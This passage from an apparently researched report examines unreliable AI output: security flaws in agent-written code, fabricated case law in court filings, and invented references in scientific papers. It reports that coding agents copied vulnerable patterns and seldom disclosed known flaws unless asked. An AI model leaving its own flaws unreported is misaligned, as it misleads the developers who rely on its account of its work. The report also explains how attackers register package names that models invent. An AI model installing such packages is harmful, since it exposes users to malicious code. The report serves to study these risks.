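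The best score rose by only one percentage point in a year, from 72% for GPT-5 Mini (Veracode, 2025) to 73% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol in October 2026. Veracode presented the 73% as a record that beat a previous high of 68%, despite its earlier report of 72%. The average is also hard to interpret as a trend because each round tests a different group of models. Veracode sells tools for finding security flaws, so it profits from concern about them, but that would not explain why it reported an improvement.

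Newer models do not always write more secure code. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) tested four Claude models on 26 short Python tasks and scanned the results with two static analyzers, which look for suspicious patterns in code without running it. The analyzers found no problems in 54% of the first drafts from Opus 4.8, 47% from Sonnet 4.6, and 35% from the newer Sonnet 5.

Surikov then had the models repair their code. When the models received the analyzers' findings along with other advice, the number of findings fell by 57% on average, but 15% to 22% of repairs introduced a new kind of finding. The same analyzers guided and graded the repairs, which may make the improvement look larger than it was. Kadam compared many techniques for writing safer code and found that they reduced analyzer warnings far more often than they raised the functional-and-secure rate, so a drop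 in warnings is weak evidence that code has become safer.

### Copying flaws from existing code

Agents usually work in projects that already contain code, and they read some of it before writing their own. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether flaws in the existing code lead agents to write similar ones. The study gave agents identical tasks and varied only the security of the surrounding code.

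In the first experiment, agents wrote 96 small web applications in a project that held up to five other finished applications, none of which the new application depended on. Compared with an otherwise empty project, insecure existing applications lowered the share of new applications that were both functional and secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, while secure ones raised it by 4.4 points. These effects are small, and the drop for any single agent could be due to chance, although all three agents tested changed in the same direction.

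The second experiment used 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. Sun and colleagues removed code at the site of a known memory flaw and asked the agent to fill the gap. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check in one version of the task and lacked it in the other. Here the difference was much larger:

| C and C++ tasks | Result |
|---|---|
| Average drop in secure solutions with insecure code nearby | 35.4 points |
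| Range across five models | 25 to 49 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, secure code nearby | 91% secure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, insecure code nearby | 42% secure |

The effect was probably stronger because agents had to use the surrounding code to fill the gap. The tasks had no neutral version, so the 35-point difference combines the harm from bad examples with the help from good ones. Sun and colleagues also selected tasks for which the project contained similar code, and counted a solution as working if the project could be built with it. The result is good evidence that agents copy flaws when a suitable example exists, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary work or whether human developers copy less.

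Instructions changed the size of the effect but didn't eliminate it. The gap between the two versions was still 11 to 32 points when the instructions included a warning about existing bugs or a general request for security. When Sun and colleagues told agents to follow the project's structure and style, the gap grew to between 39 and 55 points. Developers have good reasons to give that instruction, since maintainers in METR's study rejected patches that departed from a project's standards. It would be safer to combine the style instruction with a request for security and to fix known flaws before handing work to an agent.

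Agents could often identify the flaws they had copied when asked to check their code. Sun and colleagues took vulnerable solutions by three models and asked the agent that wrote each one whether it contained any bugs. The agents identified the specific vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the agents why they had written the code that way, and in 76.5% of cases the agents pointed to similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project.

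The models rarely mentioned possible vulnerabilities without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in its final message for 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, Opus 5 for 5.9%, and the other three models never did. Asking for a review after the code is finished therefore seems worthwhile. The experiment doesn't show how many false alarms such a review would cause, because Sun and colleagues asked the question only about vulnerable code.

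They also worry that each copied flaw could become an example for the next agent, making a code base steadily less secure. This is plausible, and the effect in the first experiment grew with the number of insecure neighbors. But they studied only one round of changes, and in a real project, reviews and repairs could slow or reverse the process.

### Tracing known vulnerabilities back to AI

Benchmarks can't show whether flaws in AI-written code reach users. The Vibe Security Radar, a public tracker from Georgia Tech, searches reported vulnerabilities for such cases. It is named after "vibe coding", which means telling an agent what a program should do and leaving the code to it.

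The tracker starts with a public security advisory, such as a CVE entry, and finds the commit that fixed the vulnerability. It uses the project's version history to find the earlier commits that added the lines changed by the fix. It checks those commits for traces of an AI tool, such as a co-author signature or a bot's email address. It then uses an AI model to judge whether a flagged commit caused the vulnerability, since it may have changed the same file for an unrelated reason.

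One case on the list concerns OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Its connection to a chat service was supposed to accept messages only from approved accounts, but it also accepted them from any account with a matching display name. Since users can change their display names, an attacker could get in by choosing the right one. As with the password in the benchmark, the code worked for honest users and failed only when someone abused it.

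By March 2026, Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* tracker had confirmed 74 cases among more than 43,000 advisories. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports that 14 were critical and 25 were high-risk. The tracker's own page lists 78 cases among 46,831 advisories up to March 24, 2026.

The true number is probably much higher. Copilot's suggestions leave no trace in a commit, and some developers delete the traces that other tools leave. The tracker also needs a public fix to work from, but it had one for only 24% of the advisories, and it can't examine closed-source software. OpenClaw had more than 300 advisories and relied heavily on AI, but the researchers could confirm only about 20 cases there. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Hanqing Zhao, who founded the tracker, said the real total was probably five to ten times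 what they detect, or roughly 400 to 700 cases. His estimate is a rough guess based on projects like OpenClaw.

Some of the confirmed cases may also be wrong. The AI model that checks them can make mistakes, and a co-author signature does not show which lines the AI wrote. These errors probably matter less than the missing cases, so 74 is still a reasonable lower bound.

Dividing 74 by the number of advisories would not give AI's share of vulnerabilities. Zhao explained in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the tracker found no evidence of AI in the other cases, which does not prove that people wrote the code.

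The rapid growth in cases is also hard to interpret. The tracker counted 6 for January 2026, 15 for February and 35 for March. By then, Claude Code accounted for more than 4% of public commits on GitHub, and its share was rising. Because Claude Code always leaves a signature, the count would rise if developers switched to it from a tool that leaves none, even if their code stayed just as secure.

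### AI-written and human-written code in real projects

*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' work with coding agents, reports flaw rates for both AI-written and human-written code. The researchers ran a static analyzer on each project before and after every commit and counted the new findings.

| How the commit was written | New security findings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| Vibe coding | 0.47 |
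| Person and AI together | 0.15 |
| Person alone | 0.12 |

Vibe-coded commits had almost four times as many analyzer findings per line as human-only commits, while code people wrote with AI was close to the human level. This suggests that human involvement helps, but users were not randomly assigned to a way of working, and they may choose vibe coding for quick prototypes or for web applications, which have more opportunities for such flaws. An analyzer can also flag harmless code or miss a real vulnerability.

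*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' "silent" pull requests, which people accepted or rejected without discussion, and found that 98.53% caused no net change in the number of vulnerabilities in the project. This is reassuring about routine changes, but a pull request that fixed one flaw and added another would also count as no net change. It is more worrying that a pull request's effect on vulnerabilities made no difference to whether people accepted it, because this suggests that security played little part in these decisions.

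Whole applications built by agents look considerably worse. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited 200 publicly deployed applications that people had made with Claude Code or Lovable, a tool for building applications by description, and found 1,186 vulnerabilities, about six per application. Without a similar audit of applications written by people, it is unclear how much of the problem is due to AI. Many of these applications might not have existed without AI, so their users face additional risks even if a human programmer would have made the same mistakes.

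### Invented package names

Programs often depend on packages, reusable code that a developer installs by name from a public registry. A language model can invent a package name, just as it can invent a reference. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails and the developer notices, which wastes time but does little harm.

An attacker can register a package name that a model has made up. Suppose a model tends to recommend a nonexistent package called "fast-pdf-reader". An attacker who discovers this can publish a package under that name with a working PDF reader and hidden code that steals passwords. The installation succeeds, the program reads PDFs correctly, and functional tests pass. Besides checking that the package exists, the developer therefore has to check who published it and whether it is trustworthy.

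Agents make this attack more serious because they can install a package themselves, whereas a person using an assistant that only suggests code can look up the name first. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of security research, lists fake packages among the familiar weaknesses that can cause direct harm once agents act on them. It also finds that most defenses and benchmarks are still designed for assistants that make suggestions. The Last Secure Code Benchmark does test agents, but it blocks internet access, so they can't install a malicious package from a registry during the test.

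### Do developers notice?

All the benchmarks above leave out the person using the AI. A developer could catch the flaws before they cause harm, or could trust the code too much and check it less than usual. Perry and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment in which some participants had an AI assistant for security-related programming tasks. According to Kadam, those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

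The second result matters because people who think their code is safe have little reason to ask for a security review. Developers in METR's 2025 trial similarly misjudged AI's effect on their speed.

Perry and colleagues' experiment is too old to show how large the effect is with current AI. Their participants used an assistant from before the spread of agents, and today's models write safer code when asked to and can find many of their own mistakes. But agents now write whole files that a developer may never read, and the agents in Sun and colleagues' experiments rarely warned about the flaws they had copied. A modern version of Perry and colleagues' experiment would therefore need to measure whether developers ask for a security check and how secure their finished code is.

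## Invented cases and quotations in court filings

A lawyer who files a chatbot's answer unchecked makes much the same mistake as a developer who merges insecure code because it runs. But courts have a check that most software projects lack, because opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look up the cases cited in a brief and tell the judge if one doesn't exist.

### The path of an invented case

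Lawyers in countries such as the US and England support their arguments with earlier court decisions, known as authorities. A citation gives the name of the case and its location in a series of reports, so "322 Neb. 892" means page 892 of volume 322 of the Nebraska Reports. A language model can make up a citation by combining likely names and numbers, as it does with scientific references, and add an invented quotation that supports the argument. If a lawyer pastes it into a brief, the opposing lawyer may look it up and find an unrelated decision at that location, or nothing. The opposing lawyer then tells the court, and the judge usually asks for a copy of the decision or an explanation.

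The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury lawsuit against an airline in which the plaintiff's lawyers filed a brief in 2023 citing at least six decisions that did not exist. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, they used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the decisions, the plaintiff's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies. ChatGPT had also written the copies, which contained more invented citations.

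The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He penalized them partly because they kept defending the fake opinions after others had raised the problem. Asking ChatGPT for the full text of the decisions did not verify them, because a model that can invent a citation can also invent the text of the opinion.

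### Errors that a lookup can't find

A nonexistent case is the easiest error to detect. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool from the nonprofit Free Law Project that compares citations with more than 18 million known ones. But a match only shows that the case exists, and other errors take more work to find.

| Error | How to find it |
|---|---|
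| The case does not exist | Look up the citation |
| The case is real, but the quotation is not | Search the decision for the quoted words |
| The case is real, but does not support the point | Read the decision |
| The case is real, but a later court overturned it | Use a citator, a service that tracks later rulings |
| The testimony or evidence does not exist | Compare the brief with the trial record |

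These errors often occur together. Charlotin counts ten instances of invented case law, one false quotation and seven misdescriptions in *Mata*. In *Prososki v. Regan*, a March 2026 divorce appeal in the Nebraska Supreme Court, a brief cited 22 problematic authorities. According to Legal AI Governance, some were entirely fictitious, and others were real cases with invented quotations and conclusions. One citation, "Kennedy v. Kennedy", combined the name of a real case with a false location, conclusion and quotations, so someone who checked only the name could have found a real case and looked no further. The lawyer's replacement brief made no substantive corrections, and the court dismissed the appeal.

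A lawyer can also remove a false quotation without correcting the error behind it. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who learned that the quotations in his brief did not exist, although the cases were real. To correct the brief, he deleted the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of what the courts had decided. The court ordered him to pay $2,500. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees, so a lack of rules or training did not cause the mistake.

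Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, reports that a defense lawyer's brief in a New Mexico murder appeal contained witnesses and police testimony made up by ChatGPT. The state's supreme court fined the lawyer and held him in contempt. A citation checker would not have caught these errors, because finding them requires knowing the trial record or searching through it, which can take far longer than looking up a case.

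### Errors that survived a review

In a federal lawsuit against Nevada brothels, an invented case remained in a brief even after the other side warned about such errors. Masnick (2026), in *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases*, quotes the judge's order at length. The plaintiff's lawyers were a local attorney, who used AI, and six attorneys from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group. They asked the judge to reconsider an earlier ruling. One defendant, Bistro, pointed out nonexistent sources, false quotations and cases that did not support the argument in their request.

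The plaintiff's next brief also contained misquotations, and Bistro reported those too. About a month later, the plaintiff's lawyers filed corrected versions. The corrected motion still cited a nonexistent case, *Cross*, and cited a real case, *Marcum*, for a point it does not address.

Both citations supported a central argument, that a contract made under threat is automatically void under Nevada law. The plaintiff's new local lawyer later admitted he could find no Nevada law to support this, so the errors had hidden a weakness in the case.

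The group's attorneys were supposed to double-check the local attorney's citations. At the hearing, one of them said that they had not read the brief in which Bistro listed the errors. The judge rejected the motion and ordered the group and the local attorney's firm to pay Bistro's legal fees. The team's seven lawyers did not correct the errors even after a detailed warning, apparently because each side relied on the other to check.

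An invented case can go unnoticed for months when opposing lawyers don't see the document that cites it, as happened at England's Crown Prosecution Service (CPS). On April 21, 2026, a senior prosecutor recorded her decision to continue prosecuting a boy for an offense he allegedly committed at age 11. The record cited a 2024 case, *R v J*, three times. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision six days later. The CPS disclosed the record to the boy's lawyers on October 7, and they discovered that *R v J* did not exist, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026).

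In a witness statement of October 15, the prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers objected that the legal principles she had attributed to *R v J* were not in *R v JTB* either. The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but dismissed the boy's challenge. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) explains that the boy's lawyer had accepted several of the principles as uncontroversial, and that the judges rejected the lawyer's criticisms of the rest.

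The error went unnoticed inside the CPS for more than five months, but the boy's lawyers found it within about a week. Checking by an opponent worked well here, but many internal documents never reach an opponent. Legal Futures reports that in an earlier CPS extradition case, two nonexistent authorities passed from one document into another prepared by a second lawyer. They were found before the hearing, so they did not affect the judgment.

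*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) describes a foreign lawyer practicing in England who used AI again after his first errors were discovered. A disciplinary tribunal struck him off in August 2026. He also had a criminal conviction, but the tribunal said it would have imposed the same penalty for the AI errors alone.

### When the origin is unclear

A citation to a nonexistent case doesn't prove that the writer used AI. The CPS judgment, for example, does not mention AI. The Guardian reported that *R v J* came from an AI summary in an internet search, but the CPS itself confirmed only that the error arose from internet research.

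In *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two citations to fictitious cases in a brief. The lawyer admitted that the cases did not exist and that she had not checked them properly. She could not explain how they got into the brief, but said that no generative AI "was used to write" that part of it. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court, in its decision of December 4, did not determine where the citations came from. It did not need to, because lawyers have to verify their citations with or without AI. The court removed the citations and the related arguments, and referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel.

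Her denial could well be true, but it does not rule out AI, because lawyers can copy an invented case from a colleague's document or a search result without knowing that a model produced it. Anyone compiling a register of AI errors has to decide whether to include such a case. Axis Intelligence listed *State v. Smith* in its tracker with generative AI as the cause, even though its rules exclude decisions that do not establish where a false citation came from.

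### Damien Charlotin's database

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started his database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations (false content that a model presents as fact) were a problem in court. He includes a decision if a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on such content. An opponent's accusation is not enough. But he makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI, so what he includes depends partly on his judgment.

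The database had 206 cases in July 2025 (MPR News, 2025). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it had 2,334 by November 23, 2026. About two thirds of the cases come from the US, where court records are easier to search. Penalties have also grown. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in March 2026, almost 22 times the fine in *Mata*.

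Hicks notes that most cases involve people representing themselves, while more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The pattern is similar in a British register, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), where 64% of entries involve people representing themselves, 18% involve lawyers, and the rest are mixed or unclear. The register also includes suspected and disputed cases.

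These shares don't show that people without lawyers are more careless with AI, because they may use it more or appear more often in the courts these registers cover. They also filed 16.8% of US federal civil cases in fiscal 2025, excluding those by prisoners, up from about 11% historically, according to *Pro Se Automation*. Among cases involving lawyers, Stanford CIS attributed 64 of 114 to the plaintiff's side and 35 to the defendant's, but these figures also don't show how often each side used AI.

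Growth in cases seems to have slowed in 2026. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. He does not think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

Part of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gave a total of 712, apparently around the end of 2025. If the quarterly figures follow the dates of the decisions, he has since added roughly 200 older cases, an increase of about a third. A similar increase would raise the third-quarter figure to about 500, above the current first-quarter figure, although the first-quarter figure may also grow.

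The database's growth is further evidence of a slowdown. It had 1,455 cases on May 17, and Vaquill AI (2026) reports 2,184 on October 10. It grew by about five cases a day between those dates, but by only three or four a day from October 10 to November 23. This comparison includes older decisions that Charlotin found late, though it depends on how much time he spent looking. A real slowdown is likely, but its size is uncertain.

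### Why the count gives no error rate

LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* compares about 955 documented US cases with roughly 40 million US cases filed since the start of 2023. This gives one in about 42,000, but as LexBlog points out, many errors go unnoticed, and most of the 40 million cases may have involved no AI. The number of decisions in a register depends on several quantities:

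$$R = N \times a \times e \times d \times w$$

Here N is the number of filings, a is the share written with AI, e is the share of those with a false citation or similar error, d is the share of those errors that opponents or judges notice, and w is the share of noticed errors that a judge describes in a decision that the register's author can find. Suppose there are 100,000 filings, 30% of them written with AI. If 1% of those contain an error, half of the errors are noticed, and a fifth of those lead to a findable decision, the register gains 30 entries. It would also gain 30 if 5% contained an error but only a tenth of the errors were noticed. The error rate is five times as high in the second case, so it can't be worked out from the number of entries alone.

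The same problem makes trends hard to interpret. Fewer entries could mean that models make fewer errors, that the remaining errors are harder to spot, or that judges no longer bother to write about them. Use of AI probably did not fall. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, from November 2026, describes how Stanford researchers tried to estimate the share of complaints (the documents that start a lawsuit) written with AI in four state courts. In Santa Clara County, more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined appeared to have been drafted with AI, compared with almost none in 2022.

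Programs that detect AI-written text are unreliable on legal documents, which use a narrow vocabulary and many standard phrases. One detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore calibrated detectors with filings from Charlotin's database, where AI use was nearly certain, and with filings from before ChatGPT.

Calibration can help correct a detector's raw figure. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a detector flags 80% of filings known to involve AI, 5% of filings from before ChatGPT and 30% of new ones. If p is the share of new filings written with AI, then 0.80p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.30, so p is one third, slightly above the raw figure of 30%. With other settings the raw figure could be far off, but the calculation would correct much of the error.

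The correction works only if the known AI filings resemble the unknown ones. The filings in Charlotin's database come from people who failed to check the output, and a careful lawyer who rewrites an AI draft may leave fewer traces of AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites a test in which paraphrasing reduced a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. It also notes that detectors disproportionately flag the writing of non-native English speakers, which could matter more as more people file without lawyers.

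Stanford's result still helps toward estimating an error rate per AI-assisted filing. But it measures how people wrote complaints, not whether they contained errors. Complaints also consist largely of factual claims and tend to cite fewer cases than briefs do. Getting an error rate would require checking every citation in a random sample of briefs, including those nobody had questioned.

### Errors in judges' own orders

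Judges have also issued orders with such errors. In a Georgia divorce case, an appeals court vacated, or canceled, a trial judge's order that relied on apparently AI-generated cases. *It’s “frighteningly likely” many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* explains that the husband's lawyer had drafted the order, a common practice in busy courts, so the judge adopted the lawyer's false citations.

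Two US federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew error-filled orders in July 2025. The chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee released letters that October in which the judges explained that an intern had used ChatGPT on one order and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on the other.

An error in a court order can do more damage than one in a brief because the order is binding until a court overturns it, and other lawyers may cite it. Even a decision that exposes invented cases may help spread them. Lee quotes a British judge who declined to name some probably fake cases because a language model might pick up the names from the published decision and cite them again.

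### Tests of legal research tools

Specialized legal research tools try to avoid invented cases by searching a collection of real documents and giving the results to the model before it answers. Magesh and colleagues (2025) found in *Hallucination-Free?* that leading tools of this kind still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if the cited source did not support it, so these rates include misdescriptions of real cases. They tested the tools in 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current products.

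In a newer test, Harvey, a company that sells AI to lawyers, evaluated whole briefs written by AI models. In part of the test, the models could search Free Law Project's collection of real cases. According to Hicks, even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or conceded points that the client did not need to give up. Hicks does not give rates for these errors, so they can't be compared with the 17% to 33% range. But they suggest that models with access to real case law can still make mistakes that only a lawyer who knows the client's case is likely to notice.

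AI can also check citations. Filevine, a legal software company, ran its own tool, LOIS, on federal filings in which judges had already identified suspected AI errors. Of 2,073 citations, LOIS flagged 38.2% for a lawyer to review and classed 8.4% as severe, which generally meant that the case did not exist, was the wrong one or did not say what the brief claimed. Filevine chose filings with known problems, so these rates do not apply to ordinary filings. LOIS found at least one issue in every document, but there was no comparison group of sound filings, so it is unclear how many of its warnings were false alarms.

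## References to papers that do not exist

An invented reference can easily reach print in a scientific paper. Peer reviewers, the experts who advise a journal or conference on whether to accept a paper, seldom check every reference, and there is no opposing side with a motive to look up citations, as there is in court. Public databases list most published papers, so references are easy to check in bulk. Several groups audited the literature this way in 2026, and their results differ by a factor of about 20, even for the same archive.

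### How an audit works

Auditors use software to extract the reference lists from the papers, split each entry into title, authors and other parts, and search for each title in databases of published work. Some real references have no match because the software misread the file, the author made a typing error or the databases lack the source. The auditors have to remove these before they can count the rest as fabricated.

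Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, audited all 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. They extracted 741,656 references and kept those that mentioned one of the conferences or arXiv, a site where researchers post preprints (papers that have not yet been through peer review). Their program compared each title with database entries using the formula

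$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d}{\max(|s_1|,\,|s_2|)}$$

where d is the number of single-character edits that turn one title into the other, and |s₁| and |s₂| are the lengths of the titles. Three wrong letters in a 60-character title give a similarity of 0.95, which is above the required 0.9.

The program found no match for 4,104 references in 2,950 papers. The researchers checked these papers by hand, using the original files and web searches, and confirmed an invented reference in 295 of them (10%).

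Skipping this last step can greatly inflate the result. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, classed 17% of 5,514 references in AI survey papers as "phantoms". But İlter's own breakdown attributes 78.5% of the phantoms to garbled text from PDF files. Only 48 references, or 0.9% of the total, resembled nothing in the databases, and some of those may be real reports or web pages. A later version of the paper has the title *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

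False alarms are a bigger problem in large audits because invented references are rare. If one reference in 10,000 is invented and a program wrongly flags one real reference in 1,000, then among a million references it would flag at most 100 invented ones and about 1,000 real ones. In an interview with 林 (*AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, 2026), Maxim Topaz, who led one of the two largest audits, called false alarms the hardest technical problem.

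### Two large audits

In *Fabricated citations*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) examined 2.47 million open-access papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. They checked the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed ID, a number that identifies a paper in the PubMed database, and flagged those that did not match the database record for their number. Automatic filters and a language model then removed misread entries and informally shortened titles. The researchers searched for the remaining titles in four databases, including Google Scholar. They counted a reference as an ordinary error if its title appeared in any of the four, and as fabricated if it appeared in none.

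They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. In a blind check of 500 entries by three reviewers, the system's precision was 91%, so about 9% of the references it labels as fabricated are probably not. The check did not measure what share of all fabricated references the system caught.

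*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (social science) and a 10% sample of PubMed Central. The team searched for each reference by title, whether or not it had an ID, and 95.1% matched. Removing non-academic sources and correcting misread titles reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%, and a Google Scholar search reduced it further.

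They estimated how many of the remaining references were invented, without trying to identify which ones. Some references had gone unmatched before language models came into use, at a fairly stable rate, so they treated that rate as the normal level of errors and counted only the excess as invented. If 100 of every 10,000 references had no match in 2021 and 127 had none in 2025, the estimate would be 27 invented references per 10,000.

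By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

That is 36 times the total from Topaz and colleagues, but the totals cover different periods and collections. A fairer comparison uses only PubMed Central and divides each total by the number of references checked.

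| PubMed Central | Topaz and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | October to December 2025 | August 2025 |
| Invented references per 10,000 papers | 51 | about 1,390 |
| References checked per paper | about 39 | about 51 |
| Invented references per 10,000 checked | about 1.3 | 27 |

### Why the audits differ

Topaz and colleagues' use of PubMed IDs probably explains most of the remaining gap. A paper that doesn't exist has no PubMed ID, so they could catch an invented reference only if it carried another paper's ID or a false one. They excluded the 23% of references without an ID, which they describe as mostly websites, books and other unindexed material, but this group would also include invented papers.

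An experiment with three AI models supports this explanation. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) found that 54% of the fabricated references had no identifier, compared with 14% of the accurate ones. The two audits would agree if about 1.1% of the references that Topaz and colleagues excluded were fabricated, a share that seems plausible.

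The method of Zhao and colleagues could overcount invented references, because it includes the effect of anything that made references harder to match after 2022. This could include garbled titles of real papers or more citations of recent work that the databases had not yet added. The method also misses invented references that use the title of a real paper, and it may miss nonexistent works that several papers cite.

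The true number is probably much closer to Zhao and colleagues' estimate. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that an analysis by *Nature* also suggested that tens of thousands of 2025 publications might contain invalid AI-generated references. Topaz and colleagues' count is better treated as a lower bound, though it is more useful for finding particular papers to correct.

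Both audits found the sharpest increase around mid-2024, when papers written with ChatGPT's help would have begun to appear in large numbers. According to Practical Neurology, the biomedical audit could not determine the cause, and it also lists misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, as possible causes. Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in arXiv fields with more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), and individual papers showed the same pattern. AI is therefore probably the main cause of the increase, though it may not explain every case.

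### Audits confirmed by hand

An audit by Sakai and colleagues found that the share of language-technology papers with an invented reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 (20 of 7,236) to 2.59% in 2025 (275 of 10,606). The share was 3.7% at EMNLP 2025, the latest conference they covered. They confirmed each case by hand, so matching errors can't explain the increase.

The count probably leaves out some affected papers, because it covered only references that mentioned arXiv or one of the conferences. The definition of a hallucinated reference was broader than the one in the biomedical audit. It included references that resembled a real paper but had at least two details wrong, such as the title and the authors.

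Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, report that the organizers of ACL 2026 found citations of nonexistent literature in more than 100 accepted papers. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) cites a figure for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, where the detection company GPTZero flagged 9,000 of 700,000 references in submissions (1.3%). The flagged references still needed a manual check, so this percentage is not a fabrication rate.

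The numbers are lower in computing education. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined 113,588 references in papers published since 2021 for *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference. They flagged 464 references as suspicious and confirmed 30 as hallucinated, in 14 papers from 2025 and 2026. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the field's largest conference, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 to 17 in a year, and 2.3% of the 2026 papers had at least one.

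Thirteen of the 30 references appeared to be entirely invented. The other 17 had real titles but false details, including at least some false authors. Both large audits would accept most references like these 17 because the titles exist, so they could miss many errors about who did the work.

The computing education audit also shows that a strict check can easily flag valid references. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 of them, the printed paper was correct and the publisher's data about the reference was wrong. Another 188 were acceptable variations.

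### How many get past moderators and journals

Moderators at arXiv screen submissions for quality before posting them, though they don't systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues compared posted papers with 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of references in rejected manuscripts did not exist, 4.5 times the rate in posted papers. Yet an estimated 78.8% of all nonexistent references were in papers that passed moderation.

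These two results are compatible because moderators reject only a small share of submissions. For example, suppose they reject 60 of 1,000 manuscripts, and the rejected manuscripts contain 4.5 invented references each while the other 940 contain one each. Moderators then stop 270 of the 1,210 invented references, or 22%.

Peer review removes few nonexistent references from the papers that journals publish. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central and found that 85.3% of those references remained. Journals may stop a larger share than this suggests, because the comparison leaves out preprints they rejected. Some of the unmatched references may also be real works missing from the databases, which editors would have no reason to remove.

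Prominent journals are only partly protected from nonexistent references. The top tenth by scientific impact had markedly fewer of them and the bottom tenth had more, but there was no clear trend among the journals in between.

Topaz told 林 that journals had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected biomedical papers by the time of the audit. He was particularly concerned about review articles, which summarize earlier research and inform medical guidelines. Review articles had 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other papers. Longer reference lists may explain some of this difference.

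### How often models invent references

*AI-assisted peer review* reports that in Walters and Wilder's 2023 test, 43% of GPT-3.5's references to real works and 24% of GPT-4's had substantial errors. That test is now mainly of historical interest, but more recent tests still find high error rates for models that work from memory.

| Model or agent | Published | Web search | Share that did not exist |
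|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | No | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | No | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini, best of ten models | 2026 | No | 11.4% without a confident match |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, worst of ten | 2026 | No | 56.8% without a confident match |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2026 | No | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 2026 | No | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 2026 | No | 50% |
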